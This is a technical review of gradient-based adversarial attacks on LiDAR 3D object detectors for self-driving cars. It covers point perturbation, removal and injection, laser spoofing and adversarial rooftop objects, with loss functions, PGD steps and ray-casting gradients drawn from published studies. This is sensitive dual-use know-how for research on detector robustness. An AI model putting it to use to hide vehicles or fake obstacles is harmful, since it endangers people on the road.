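# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on LiDAR object detectors, and the defences against them

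## How LiDAR detectors work and what an attacker may know

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures the shape of the surroundings with laser pulses. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones use it to locate nearby vehicles, people and obstacles. The sensor produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions. A neural network called a detector then predicts a box around each object in the cloud, with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the points, or to the objects in front of the sensor, that makes the detector err. The attack is gradient-based if the attacker computes how a small shift of each point, or of each part of an object's surface, would raise or lower the detector's score, and then makes the shifts that most degrade the detector's output.

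Research on such attacks began with images, where a printed sticker can be enough to change a classifier's output. Print has little effect on a laser sensor. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) points out that LiDAR measures geometry directly and bypasses surface texture, so an attacker who uses a physical object has to rely on its shape. The attacker's freedom to do this depends on how the sensor produces a scan.

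### How a scan arises

The sensor fires pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and times the light that comes back. If a pulse returns after a time t, the surface that reflected it is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. The direction and distance give the position of one point.

Cao and colleagues write this as a rule for a simulator. For a ray with direction r, the measured point is t·r, where t is the smallest positive number for which t·r lies on a surface. Each ray therefore yields one point, on the nearest surface it meets, and everything behind that surface is missing from the scan. When they insert a simulated object into a recorded street scene, they delete the background points the object would have blocked.

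A LiDAR measures nothing between its rays. According to *AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), LiDARs on vehicles typically space their beams 0.1 to 0.4 degrees apart horizontally and 0.17 to 2 degrees apart vertically. At 0.2 degrees, neighbouring points on a surface 50 m away are 17.5 cm apart. The Velodyne HDL-64E, used in much of the research on these attacks, has 64 lines about 0.4 degrees apart. At 20 m the lines are roughly 14 cm apart, so only three or four of them hit an object half a metre tall. Details finer than the spacing may fall between the rays, and a small movement of the car changes which parts of a bumpy surface the rays hit.

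Each point usually has a fourth number, the intensity of the returned light, which depends on how well the surface reflects. Most experiments on adversarial shapes leave it out. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets intensity to zero for every point, partly because the values differ so much between sensor models. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses versions of its detectors that take no intensity as input. These results therefore measure the effect of shape alone on detectors that have no intensity information.

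### From points to boxes

A point cloud is an unordered list of points, dense near the sensor and sparse far away, and its length varies. Standard convolutional networks require a regular grid, and detectors differ in how they handle this mismatch.

*PIXOR* (Yang, Luo and Urtasun, 2018) represents the scene as a grid seen from above, with height as a set of extra channels, much as an image has channels for red, green and blue. The detector can then use ordinary two-dimensional convolution, which greatly reduces computation (*Enabling 3D Object Detection with a Low-Resolution LiDAR*, 2021). In the version that Tu and colleagues attacked, each small cell records only whether it contains a point. An attacker who moves a point within its cell does not change the detector's input, so the gradient with respect to the point's position is zero almost everywhere.

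*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2019) replaced such fixed rules with learned ones. Its detector sorts the points into vertical columns, called pillars. A small network computes a description of each pillar from the points inside it, and a two-dimensional detector then uses these descriptions to find objects. SECOND (2018) and Voxel R-CNN (2021) divide space into voxels, small boxes that, unlike pillars, are also limited in height. PointRCNN (2019) processes the raw points without a grid, and PV-RCNN (2020) combines point and voxel features.

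The other large difference between detectors is the number of stages. One-stage detectors, such as PIXOR, PointPillars and SECOND, predict boxes directly. Two-stage detectors, such as PointRCNN, PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN, first propose regions that probably contain an object and then refine each proposal. *Deep learning for 3D Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, reports that one-stage designs are faster and that real-time systems mostly use them. Cheng and colleagues found it hard to carry gradients back through the refinement, so the second stage makes an attack more difficult.

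Whatever its design, a detector ends by applying a cut-off to decide which candidates count as objects. For example, in the version of Baidu's Apollo driving platform that Cao and colleagues attacked, a network scores every cell of a grid seen from above. The software groups cells whose score for containing an obstacle exceeds 0.5, then discards any group whose average confidence is 0.1 or less or that holds three points or fewer. An attacker can make an object disappear by pushing it below any one of these limits.

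### Overlap and average precision

Researchers judge a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the space that two boxes share divided by the total space they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. The usual requirement for cars is 0.7, which is strict. For example, if a car is 4 m long and the predicted box is exactly the right size but 0.75 m too far forward, the two boxes share 3.25 m of length and together cover 4.75 m. Their IoU is 0.68, so the car counts as missed even though the predicted box covers most of it.

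Researchers compute IoU either in 3D or from above, ignoring height. A correctly placed box that is 1.5 m tall instead of 0.9 m would pass the test from above but fail it in 3D. The choice matters for attacks that put an object on a car's roof, because the extra points can stretch or shift the box vertically.

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance in one number. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. With a high confidence threshold, a detector outputs few boxes, most of them correct. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision tends to drop. AP is the average of precision over the range of recall, which is the area under the precision-recall curve. It therefore depends on which objects the detector finds, how well the boxes fit, and whether correct boxes get higher confidence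 scores than false ones.

The table shows the AP for cars that Cheng and colleagues report for five detectors on KITTI before any attack. KITTI is a public dataset of street scenes recorded with the Velodyne sensor. The required IoU is 0.7.

| Detector | Representation | Stages | AP in 3D | AP from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | pillars | one | 77.57 | 86.76 |
| SECOND | voxels | one | 81.82 | 88.72 |
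| PointRCNN | raw points | two | 78.67 | 85.67 |
| PV-RCNN | points and voxels | two | 84.37 | 88.92 |
| Voxel R-CNN | voxels | two | 85.66 | 89.15 |

All five detectors date from 2018 to 2021. They were still the standard targets in 2025. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested six detectors, four of which appear in this table.

### What the attacker wants and where the attack enters

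The classical definition of an adversarial example comes from image research. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) defines it, for an input x and a model F, as the input x′ closest to x for which F(x′) differs from F(x). Keeping x′ close to x makes the change inconspicuous. This definition carries over fairly easily to a recorded point cloud, but it fits a physical object badly. An oddly shaped object on a car roof is plainly visible, and the practical limits on it are its size, its smoothness and whether anyone could build it.

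A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there. Cao and colleagues hide the adversarial object itself, an obstacle lying on the road, while Tu and colleagues hide a car that carries the object on its roof. Hiding the car is harder because its own points remain in the scan and still look like a car. A label-changing attack leaves the object detected but changes its class, so that a box-like obstacle, for instance, is reported as a pedestrian. Other attacks try to make the detector report an obstacle where there is none.

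An attack can reach the detector by three routes. The most direct is to edit recorded points on a computer by shifting, adding or deleting them. This is easy and gives the optimiser great freedom, but the result may be a point cloud that no scan could produce. Tu and colleagues explain that the lasers have fixed angles, so points can lie only along certain rays. A point moved sideways off its ray corresponds to no possible measurement, and two points on one ray conflict with the rule that the nearest surface hides the rest. Results from edited points are evidence about the network, but applying them to a car on the road requires further argument.

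In a spoofing attack, the attacker aims laser light at the sensor so that false points appear in the point cloud or real ones disappear. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari cite work in which a spoofer injected 6,000 points, but they doubt that attackers can in practice place points where the attack code would put them. Zhu and colleagues add that the equipment is complex and has to stay aimed at the LiDAR of a moving vehicle.

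An attacker can also place objects in the scene without tampering with the sensor or its data. Zhu and colleagues describe two variants, in which the attacker optimises either the positions of ordinary reflective objects around the target ("arbitrary objects") or the shape of a single object (an "adversarial object"). Gradients have been most useful for the second variant. Its great advantage is that the sensor generates the points by scanning the object, so any point the object returns can occur in a real scan.

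### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the detector's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. Li and colleagues warn that no clear line separates these categories from the "grey-box" cases in between. The LiDAR literature supports this, because studies that use the label "black-box" give their attackers quite different capabilities.

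Some black-box attackers search by query. They submit many candidate shapes to the target detector, read its confidence scores and generate new candidates from the best ones. Cao and colleagues and Tu and colleagues both do this. It requires repeated access to the scores, which is much more than an attacker gets by observing a car from outside. Other attackers compute gradients through a surrogate, a detector of their own, and hope that the finished shape transfers, meaning that it also works on a target they have never queried. Cheng and colleagues combine the two methods in what they call their black-box setting. They take the gradient from the surrogate but keep a step only if it also lowers the loss on the target, so the attacker must be able to query the target throughout. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari use "black-box" for an attack weaker than any of these. They perturb points without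 optimisation, using the rule of thumb that an object's outer points matter most.

An attacker with full knowledge of a detector may still lack a useful gradient. PIXOR represents the scene as cells that are either occupied or empty, and no useful gradient passes through them, even for an attacker who has every weight. Tu and colleagues therefore attacked it with a genetic algorithm. White-box access becomes useful only once the attacker has replaced such steps with smooth ones.

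Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari object to the white-box assumption because nobody can guarantee access to gradients in the real world. Cao and colleagues had already defended the assumption with Claude Shannon's principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Their position seems stronger for testing a detector, particularly when the software is open, as Apollo's is. The objection is still valid for estimating how likely an attack is on a given company's cars. Any physical attacker also needs to know something about the sensor. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the LiDAR's mounting position and angular resolution, and consider both easy to obtain.

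### Four meanings of "attack success rate"

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate, but these rates are not comparable because studies count successes differently. Suppose that a detector finds 80 of 100 cars before an attack, and 60 of those 80 and no others afterwards. The success rate is 40% if every car missed after the attack counts, but 25% (20 out of 80) if only the cars that the detector found before the attack count.

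Cao and colleagues place one object in 45 combinations of position and orientation and report the share in which the detector misses it, so 32 misses give a rate of 71%. This rate includes any misses that would have happened without the attack. In the group's road test, for example, the detector missed an ordinary box of the same size in 6 of 18 frames. Tu and colleagues count only the cars that the detector found before the attack, and report the share it no longer finds at an IoU above 0.7. Because this figure depends on the IoU threshold, they also plot recall over a range of thresholds.

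Zhu and colleagues simulate a car driving towards a target vehicle and define the success rate as the share of frames in the approach in which the detector misses the target. This percentage describes one encounter with one vehicle, and successive frames are very similar, so a hundred frames provide far less evidence than a hundred cars would. It also doesn't show when the misses occur. Misses in 80% of frames could form one long stretch or be scattered throughout the approach, and a tracker that links frames over time would cope much better with scattered misses. In a separate test, they report a "survival rate", the share of 200 adversarial objects that still hide the car at a given distance.

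Cheng and colleagues define the success rate as the relative loss of AP instead of counting cars or frames. The rate is (p₀ − pₐ)/p₀, where p₀ is the AP before the attack and pₐ the AP after it. In one of their white-box attacks on PointPillars, the rate is 44.26%. The 3D AP before the attack was 77.57, so the AP afterwards is 77.57 × (1 − 0.4426), or about 43.2.

The 44% figure does not mean that 44% of the cars vanished, because AP also falls when a box stays on its car but slips below the required overlap, or when its score drops below those of false boxes. Measured from above, the same attack has a success rate of 23.58%, which corresponds to a fall in AP from 86.76 to about 66.3. Both calculations use the same objects, scenes and predicted boxes, and differ only in that the second ignores height. The large gap between them suggests that in many of the supposed successes the detector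 still reported a car at about the right place on the road.

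## Attacks that optimise the points directly

A recorded scan is a list of coordinates, and a white-box attacker can compute how each coordinate affects the detector's output. What remains is to choose a loss and take small steps that reduce it without changing the scan too much. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, developed this approach for PointNet, a network that assigns a class to a single object. For an original cloud x, they searched for a cloud x′ that minimises

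f(x′) + λ·D(x, x′).

The term f is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the class the attacker wants, or zero once the attacker's class scores highest. D measures the size of the change, and λ is the weight on D. Slightly shifting existing points made PointNet output the chosen class in 100% of cases.

Detectors need a different loss because they produce many overlapping candidate boxes, and an attacker who suppresses one may leave another that covers the same car. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, gives a loss that sums over the candidates:

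L = −Σ IoU(pᵢ, p*)·log(1 − sᵢ).

Here pᵢ is a candidate box, sᵢ its confidence and p* the true box. L is small only when every box that overlaps the object has low confidence, and confident boxes dominate the sum. For example, a box with an IoU of 0.8 contributes 1.84 at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.08 at a confidence of 0.1.

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested a related attack that minimises the detector's confidence, calculated as √(class probability × IoU score), where the IoU score is the detector's prediction of how well its box fits the object. The attack's three versions move points (perturbation), delete them (detachment) and add new ones (attachment).

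### Projected gradient descent

The simplest way to move the points is projected gradient descent (PGD). Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, applied it to the detector's training loss, which measures how far the predicted boxes are from the true ones. The attacker wants this loss to rise and therefore minimises J, the negative of the training loss plus a penalty on the size of the shifts. The procedure is:

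1. Shift every point by a small random amount.
2. Compute the gradient ∇J with respect to all coordinates of the current cloud X.
3. Replace X by X − α·∇J/‖∇J‖, where α is the step size.
4. If a point is now further than ε from its original position p, pull it back to p + ε·δ/‖δ‖, where δ is its total shift.
5. Return to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete.

The fourth step is projection, which keeps each point within a distance ε of its original position. Zhang, Hou and Yuan ran 40 iterations with a step size of ε/30. If ε is 10 cm, each iteration moves a point by at most 3.3 mm, so 40 iterations could move it 13 cm without projection. Projection moves a point that has drifted 12 cm back to 10 cm from its original position, in the same direction.

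PGD works less well on detectors that divide space into voxels. Most of these detectors first average the points in each voxel, so all the points in a voxel have the same gradient and the attack moves them together. A shift of a few centimetres can also move a point into the next voxel, where the gradient no longer applies.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan measured the effect on SECOND with voxels 5 cm wide and 10 cm high, comparing its mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over the object classes, before and after the attack. With a limit of 7 cm, the mAP on attacked scans was 103% of the clean value, so the attack slightly helped the detector. Moving the points opposite to the computed direction lowered the figure to 86%, and to 71% with a limit of 10 cm. With voxels 20 cm wide, the computed direction was more effective than its opposite. A detector with small voxels can therefore look robust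 only because the attacker is following a misleading gradient.

### Removing and adding points

Deleting a point is a discrete change, so a gradient can't directly measure its effect. Zhang, Hou and Yuan instead rank points by saliency, the length of the loss gradient at each point. They delete the most salient points in ten rounds and recompute the ranking each time, because a point's importance depends on which others remain. The method assumes that the points whose positions most affect the loss are also the ones whose removal most affects it, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

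An attacker who adds points must choose where to start them, since a new point could go anywhere in space. Xiang and colleagues start with copies of existing points and use optimisation to shift them. The attacker can discard copies that barely move because they leave the shape unchanged. The method also works with compact clusters of points near the object. Three clusters misled PointNet in 99.3% of cases, two in 98.2% and one in 78.8%.

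To attack detectors, Zhang, Hou and Yuan add points that start as copies of the most salient ones. The attacked cloud then has more points than the original, so they cannot measure the change by pairing each point with its shifted version. They instead use the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, in both directions.

### LiDAR-SHIELD

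In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) combined these attacks in a tool that can run them against any detector. They tested SECOND and PointPillars on KITTI and on 3,000 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. The perturbation attack moved each point by up to 5, 7 or 10 cm. The removal attack deleted 0.5 to 1.5% of all points, and the injection attack added 300 points that could shift by up to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 m. The table shows what percentage of its clean mAP each detector kept, so 33 means a loss of about two thirds.

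| Attack | Limit | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 5 cm | 90.91 | 33.02 | 89.06 | 22.82 |
| Perturbation | 7 cm | 83.10 | 19.56 | 82.80 | 13.87 |
| Perturbation | 10 cm | 65.48 | 10.59 | 73.21 | 3.46 |
| Removal | 0.5% | 83.15 | 80.25 | 95.28 | 89.97 |
| Removal | 1.0% | 74.18 | 62.07 | 91.77 | 85.23 |
| Removal | 1.5% | 67.98 | 57.40 | 85.32 | 80.02 |
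| Injection | 0.3 m | 71.73 | 87.85 | 87.72 | 95.93 |
| Injection | 0.5 m | 65.28 | 75.83 | 78.46 | 93.90 |
| Injection | 0.7 m | 71.12 | 76.76 | 77.24 | 89.72 |

PointPillars lost two thirds of its accuracy on KITTI when the points moved by no more than 5 cm, while SECOND lost 9%. SECOND's KITTI results are close to those that Zhang, Hou and Yuan obtained with the reversed direction (92, 86 and 71%). Its CARLA results match those in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) almost exactly, but this is weak confirmation because the two groups share most of their members and used the same kind of simulated recording. The earlier paper also includes smaller shifts, with SECOND keeping 98.8% of its mAP at 1 cm and 93.3% at 3 cm.

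A small percentage of a scan's points can include every point on an object. With rays 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the back of a car 20 m away returns fewer than 300 points. Removing 0.5% of a 100,000-point scan deletes 500 points, enough to remove the back of that car. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues show a case in which removing 1% of the points erased a whole object.

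Injecting points hurt SECOND more than PointPillars, and a larger distance limit did not always strengthen the attack. On KITTI, SECOND performed better under attack with a limit of 0.7 m than with 0.5 m. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that the larger limit lets the added points drift away from where they matter most.

Gkillas and colleagues also ran LiDAttack, a black-box attack. It combines a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. LiDAttack places 20 points within half a metre of each target's box and may query the detector up to 1,000 times per target. On KITTI it reduced SECOND's mAP by 25%, from 70.43 to 52.51, while the gradient-based injection reduced it by 28 to 35%. Gradients gave a moderate advantage, although the budgets differ, since LiDAttack has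 20 points for each target and the gradient-based injection has 300 for the scene. They did not run LiDAttack on PointPillars.

They conclude from the perturbation results that voxel detectors are less sensitive to moved points than pillar detectors. Chandorkar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with two pillar detectors (PointPillars and PillarNeSt) and two voxel detectors (CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D). On nuScenes, another public driving dataset, the IoU-based perturbation attack reduced CenterPoint's AP for cars by 65.5%. Detachment reduced it by 15.1%, attachment by 3.9%, and LiDAttack not at all.

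PointPillars is the only detector in both studies, and the studies use different datasets and losses. Chandorkar and colleagues also expected their perturbation attack to suit voxel detectors. Neither study supports a general ranking of pillar and voxel detectors, because the detectors differ in much more than the shape of their cells.

### Rays and surfaces

A real LiDAR could not have produced most of these attacked scans, because their points no longer match the laser's rays one to one. At 20 m, moving a point 7 cm sideways can put it on the next ray, which already has a point. When an attacker adds 300 points and deletes none, the new points lie between rays or give some rays a second return.

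In a real scan, the points must lie on a surface as well as on their rays, unless something outside interferes with the sensor. If an attack moves one point on a car door 10 cm forward and its neighbour, 7 cm to the side, 10 cm back, the scan shows a 20 cm step in the door. Removing points is easier to reconcile with a real sensor, since some dark surfaces return too little light to register.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan argue that all three attacks are plausible even without an attacker, because sensors make range errors, bad weather deletes points, and light from other cars' LiDARs can add false ones. These effects do produce similar kinds of errors, but they aren't coordinated to raise a detector's loss, and the results above depend on that coordination.

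### Spoofing with and without gradients

Spoofed points don't have to lie on a real surface, because the attacker's light can create a return where there is no object, but they must still lie on the sensor's rays. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao et al., 2019) uses optimisation to choose where to inject the points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun et al., 2020) presents an attack that needs no access to the model, and proposes occlusion checks as a defence.

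A 2022 workshop paper by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*, constrains the gradient method so that injected points stay on the LiDAR's rays. They write each injected point as R·u, where u is the fixed direction of a ray and R is the distance. The optimiser can change only R, so it uses the component of the point's gradient along u. Each ray carries at most one injected point. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector and can inject fewer than 100 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees.

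To hide an object, Yang and colleagues placed the points above it, where they would not block its own returns. In digital tests on KITTI, with 100 objects per class, this hid 84% of cars and all pedestrians and cyclists from PointPillars, but only about half of each class from SECOND. They suspect that PointPillars is more vulnerable because points above an object fall into the same pillars as the object and mix with its features, whereas in SECOND they fall into separate voxels.

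Yang and colleagues also tried to make the detectors report objects that were not there. SECOND reported a false pedestrian or cyclist in 99% of attempts, but a false car in only 18%. PointPillars reported a false car in 29%. The team thinks cars were harder because the attack started the points at random positions inside the box, while a real car's points lie near its edges.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) uses gradients to decide which rays to disturb. It divides the view into frustums, here vertical wedges of rays one degree wide. The attacker first makes two saliency maps offline, one for all cars and one for all pedestrians. To make them, the method moves each object's points towards their true positions in 25 steps, adds up the gradients along the way, and sums the results over thousands of scenes. During the attack, the attacker looks up which frustums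 cover the most salient parts of the target, then either shifts the points in those frustums along their rays or removes them.

The attacker doesn't have to optimise again for each target, and doesn't need the victim's weights if a map from another detector works. With 30 frustums on KITTI, a map made with PointPillars hid 94.84% of cars from SECOND, more than SECOND's own map did (88.12%). SECOND's map hid 97.63% of cars from PointPillars.

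In digital tests by You et al., frustums chosen by saliency hid more targets than imitations of two earlier frustum attacks, which disturb the central region of the object. For cars 5 to 8 m away on nuScenes, 20 frustums chosen by saliency hid 96.55% of the targets, while the same number hid 78.29% and 73.47% in the imitated attacks. For pedestrians on KITTI, three frustums chosen by saliency hid 97%, compared with about 74% for each of the earlier attacks.

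The budgets are large relative to the objects. Against PointPillars on KITTI, the attack needed 30 frustums to reduce recall to zero, which is three fifths of the 50-frustum region around the car. Random choice needed all 50. You et al. also hid 94.5% of cars about 25 m away with five frustums. At that distance the back of a car is only about four degrees wide, so five frustums can cover all of it, and this result shows little about saliency.

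*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) uses driving sequences from Waymo's public dataset to benchmark spoofing attacks that involve no optimisation. The injection attack inserts a real vehicle's recorded points 15 to 20 m ahead and uses simulated rays to decide which points the sensor would register. The removal attack deletes 90 to 100% of the points in a sector aimed at a real vehicle. Both attacks are simulated, and the results have not yet been checked against spoofing hardware.

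An injection succeeds if the detector outputs a box that overlaps the false vehicle with an IoU of at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no box meets that threshold for the real vehicle. The removal rates count only frames in which the simulated attack fired, so they overstate how often a vehicle would disappear in practice. The table shows five of the nine detectors. The injections use 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place on the road, and the removals use a 60-degree sector.

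| Detector | Frames used | Clean mAP | Injection success | Removal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Injection succeeded in 14 to 23% of cases with 100 to 200 points, a range that includes Sun and colleagues' 140. Yang and colleagues created false cars at a similar rate with fewer than 100 optimised points. The detectors and datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that copying a real car's points is a strong alternative to optimising from a random start.

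Zhang, Panse and colleagues emphasise that detectors with higher clean accuracy resist removal better but detect injected vehicles more often. The number of frames each detector uses may explain much of this pattern. DSVT, which uses one frame, is almost as accurate as PTT, but its results under attack are closer to those of CenterPoint. When CenterPoint uses four frames instead of one, injection success rises from 32% to 45% and removal success falls from 77% to 59%.

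Using earlier frames offers only limited protection, because the current frame has the most influence. In one removal test, the four-frame CenterPoint missed about 47% of targets in the first attacked frame, even though the other three frames it used were clean. The miss rate reached about 90% when all four frames were attacked, then fell to 15% at the first clean frame after the attack.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues attribute detectors' vulnerability to injection to a common training practice. Developers paste recorded objects into other scenes to give the detector more examples, often without respecting occlusion, and a pasted car looks much like a spoofed one. To separate this explanation from the effect of memory, they added a module to a single-frame detector, PHiM, that predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied. Removal attacks then succeeded less often in all six settings,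 but injection attacks succeeded more often in five. They take this as support for the training explanation. A more direct test would be to compare the results with those of the same detector trained without pasted objects.

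## Making the sensor and the detector differentiable

An attacker who edits a recorded scan can move each point separately, but one who places an object on the road controls only the object's surface. The sensor's rays determine where on that surface the points fall, so to use gradients, this attacker has to know how moving a piece of the surface moves the points, and how moving the points changes the detector's score.

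The surface is usually described as a mesh, a set of triangles that share corner points called vertices. For their LiDAR-Adv method, Cao and colleagues write the path from a mesh S to the detector's output as M(Φ(R(S))). R is a simulated sensor that turns the mesh into points, Φ is the preprocessing that turns the points into the network's input, and M is the neural network. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to a vertex is the product of three derivatives, one for each step. M is already differentiable, since developers train networks with gradients. But R and Φ both contain steps whose derivative is zero or undefined, and a zero in one factor makes the whole product zero.

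Attacks on image models use a similar chain. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable renderers, gives an example in which the loss depends on the image, the image depends on the directions the triangles face, and those directions depend on the vertices. Moving a vertex in that example changes how light falls on the object, whereas with a LiDAR it changes how far the light travels.

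### Casting rays at a mesh

For each ray, the simulator must find which triangle the ray hits and at what distance. Tu and colleagues use the Möller–Trumbore algorithm for this, as do Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Cascaded Camera-LiDAR 3D Object Detection Models*, which attacks a detector that uses both camera and LiDAR data.

Put the sensor at the origin, and let r be the ray's direction (a vector of length 1) and a, b and c the corners of a triangle. Any point in the triangle's plane is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that sum to 1. These are its barycentric weights. The algorithm solves

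t·r = w₁·a + w₂·b + w₃·c

for the distance t and the weights. Because the weights sum to 1, there are three unknowns in all, and the three coordinates supply three linear equations. The ray hits the triangle if t is positive and no weight is negative. If the ray hits several triangles, the simulator keeps the hit with the smallest t.

Recent simulators such as *FGGS-LiDAR* (2025) also treat each return as the nearest intersection of a ray with a triangle mesh. *FGGS-LiDAR* gives every beam its own thread on a graphics processor and sorts the triangles into nested boxes, so that a ray can skip most of them. Speed matters because the attacker repeats the scan at every optimisation step. Cao and colleagues' scan has about 2,000 horizontal and 60 vertical angles, or about 120,000 rays. Testing all of them against the 320 triangles of Abdelfattah and colleagues' mesh would take about 38 million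 intersection tests. Tu and colleagues avoid most of this work by casting only the rays near the object.

### Inserting the object into a real scan

The rest of the scene comes from a recording. Cao and colleagues compute each ray's direction by dividing the recorded point's position by its distance from the sensor. They prefer this to using the manufacturer's specifications because it preserves the noise and fluctuations of a real device. Each ray has up to two candidate returns, the recorded point and a point on the mesh, and the simulator keeps the nearer one. If the recorded point is on the road 24 m along the ray and the mesh is 18 m along it, only the point at 18 m remains. Where the mesh dips below the ground, the road is nearer, so the road points remain.

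If a ray returned nothing, the recording has no point from which to work out its direction. This hardly matters for an object on the road, since the rays that hit it would otherwise hit the road or something behind it. But if the object is on a car's roof with open sky behind it, some of the rays that should hit it would be missing. Tu and colleagues and Abdelfattah and colleagues, who both use rooftop objects, instead generate rays at the sensor's known angular spacing. Abdelfattah and colleagues also add a small amount of noise typical of the sensor.

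Both groups then add the rendered points to the original scan, and neither describes deleting the background points behind the object. If those points were kept, a single ray could have two returns, one from the object and one from a building behind it. No real scan would contain these extra background points, but they lie outside the car's box, so they probably have little effect on the results.

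### How a vertex moves a point

Suppose the attacker moves corner a by a small displacement δ. The ray stays where it is, so the return can only slide along it, from t to t + dt. Differentiating both sides of the equation above gives

dt·r = w₁·δ + (dw₁·a + dw₂·b + dw₃·c).

The bracket describes how the hit shifts across the triangle. The weights still sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero, which makes the bracket a combination of the triangle's edges. It therefore lies in the triangle's plane. Let n be the triangle's normal, the unit vector perpendicular to that plane. Taking the dot product of both sides with n removes the bracket and leaves

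dt = w·(n·δ)/(n·r),

where w is the barycentric weight of the corner that moved.

When a triangle squarely faces the sensor, n = −r. If a ray hits it where w = 0.5 and the attacker moves the vertex 10 cm towards the sensor, then n·δ is 10 cm and n·r is −1, so dt is −5 cm and the return moves 5 cm closer. If the attacker moves the vertex sideways instead, n·δ is zero and the return doesn't change.

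The change in range also depends on the triangle's angle to the ray. If the normal is 60 degrees away from the line back to the sensor, n·r is −0.5, and pushing the same vertex out by 10 cm along the normal brings the return 10 cm closer. If the ray almost grazes the triangle, with n·r at −0.1, the formula gives 50 cm. That prediction is unreliable because the formula holds only while the ray stays on the same triangle.

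To get the gradient at the vertex, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the return's position. This ray then contributes

w·(g·r)/(n·r)·n

to the vertex's gradient. Only the part of g along the ray counts, as in the method by Yang and colleagues that slides injected points along their rays. The vertex receives such a contribution from every ray that hits one of its triangles. Moving it shifts all those returns together, which is why an attacker with a mesh has much less freedom than one who edits points.

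In a single scan, the rays miss many triangles. Abdelfattah and colleagues start from a sphere with a radius of 40 cm, and about 160 of its 320 triangles face the sensor. At 20 m, with rays 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, only about 50 rays hit the sphere, so at least 110 of the visible triangles have no return. A vertex surrounded by such triangles has a gradient of zero. Optimising over many positions of the object helps reach the missed triangles, because the rays land elsewhere each time.

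### Rays that start or stop hitting

The derivation assumes that each ray keeps hitting the same triangle, which fails at the edge of an object. Suppose a ray passes 1 mm to the side of a flat-fronted post 10 m away and hits a wall 30 m away. If the attacker widens the post by 2 mm, the return jumps from 30 m to 10 m, and the point moves from the wall to the post. The derivative of the distance with respect to the post's width is zero on either side of the jump, so the gradient doesn't show that widening the post would add a point to it.

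The number of points affects detection. Apollo uses the number of points in each cell as a network input, and uses the number of points again in the final cut-off. The ray-casting gradient can help an attacker move the points an object already returns, but it can't directly help the attacker make the object return fewer.

Image renderers face the same problem at every outline, but a pixel's brightness is an average over a small area, so it changes gradually as the outline moves. If a white object on a black background covers half of a pixel, the brightness is 0.5, and if the edge advances by a tenth of a pixel, it becomes 0.6. The true derivative is 1 per pixel width. But a renderer estimates the average from individual sample rays, and each ray returns either white or black, with a derivative of zero. Wang (2024) explains in *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* that naive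 automatic differentiation treats the derivative of an integral as the integral of the derivative, which is wrong wherever an outline moves.

Researchers in computer graphics have found several remedies, one of which is to calculate the missing term at the edge itself. *Differentiable Rendering of Neural SDFs through Reparameterization* (2022) describes this term as a set of Dirac deltas, infinitely narrow spikes along the edges, and traces the idea of placing samples directly on them to an algorithm from 2018. According to Wang, such methods often need complex data structures to find the edges, while methods that spread the term over a wider area usually produce much noisier gradients. Wang's method compromises by also accepting rays that pass near a surface without exactly grazing it.

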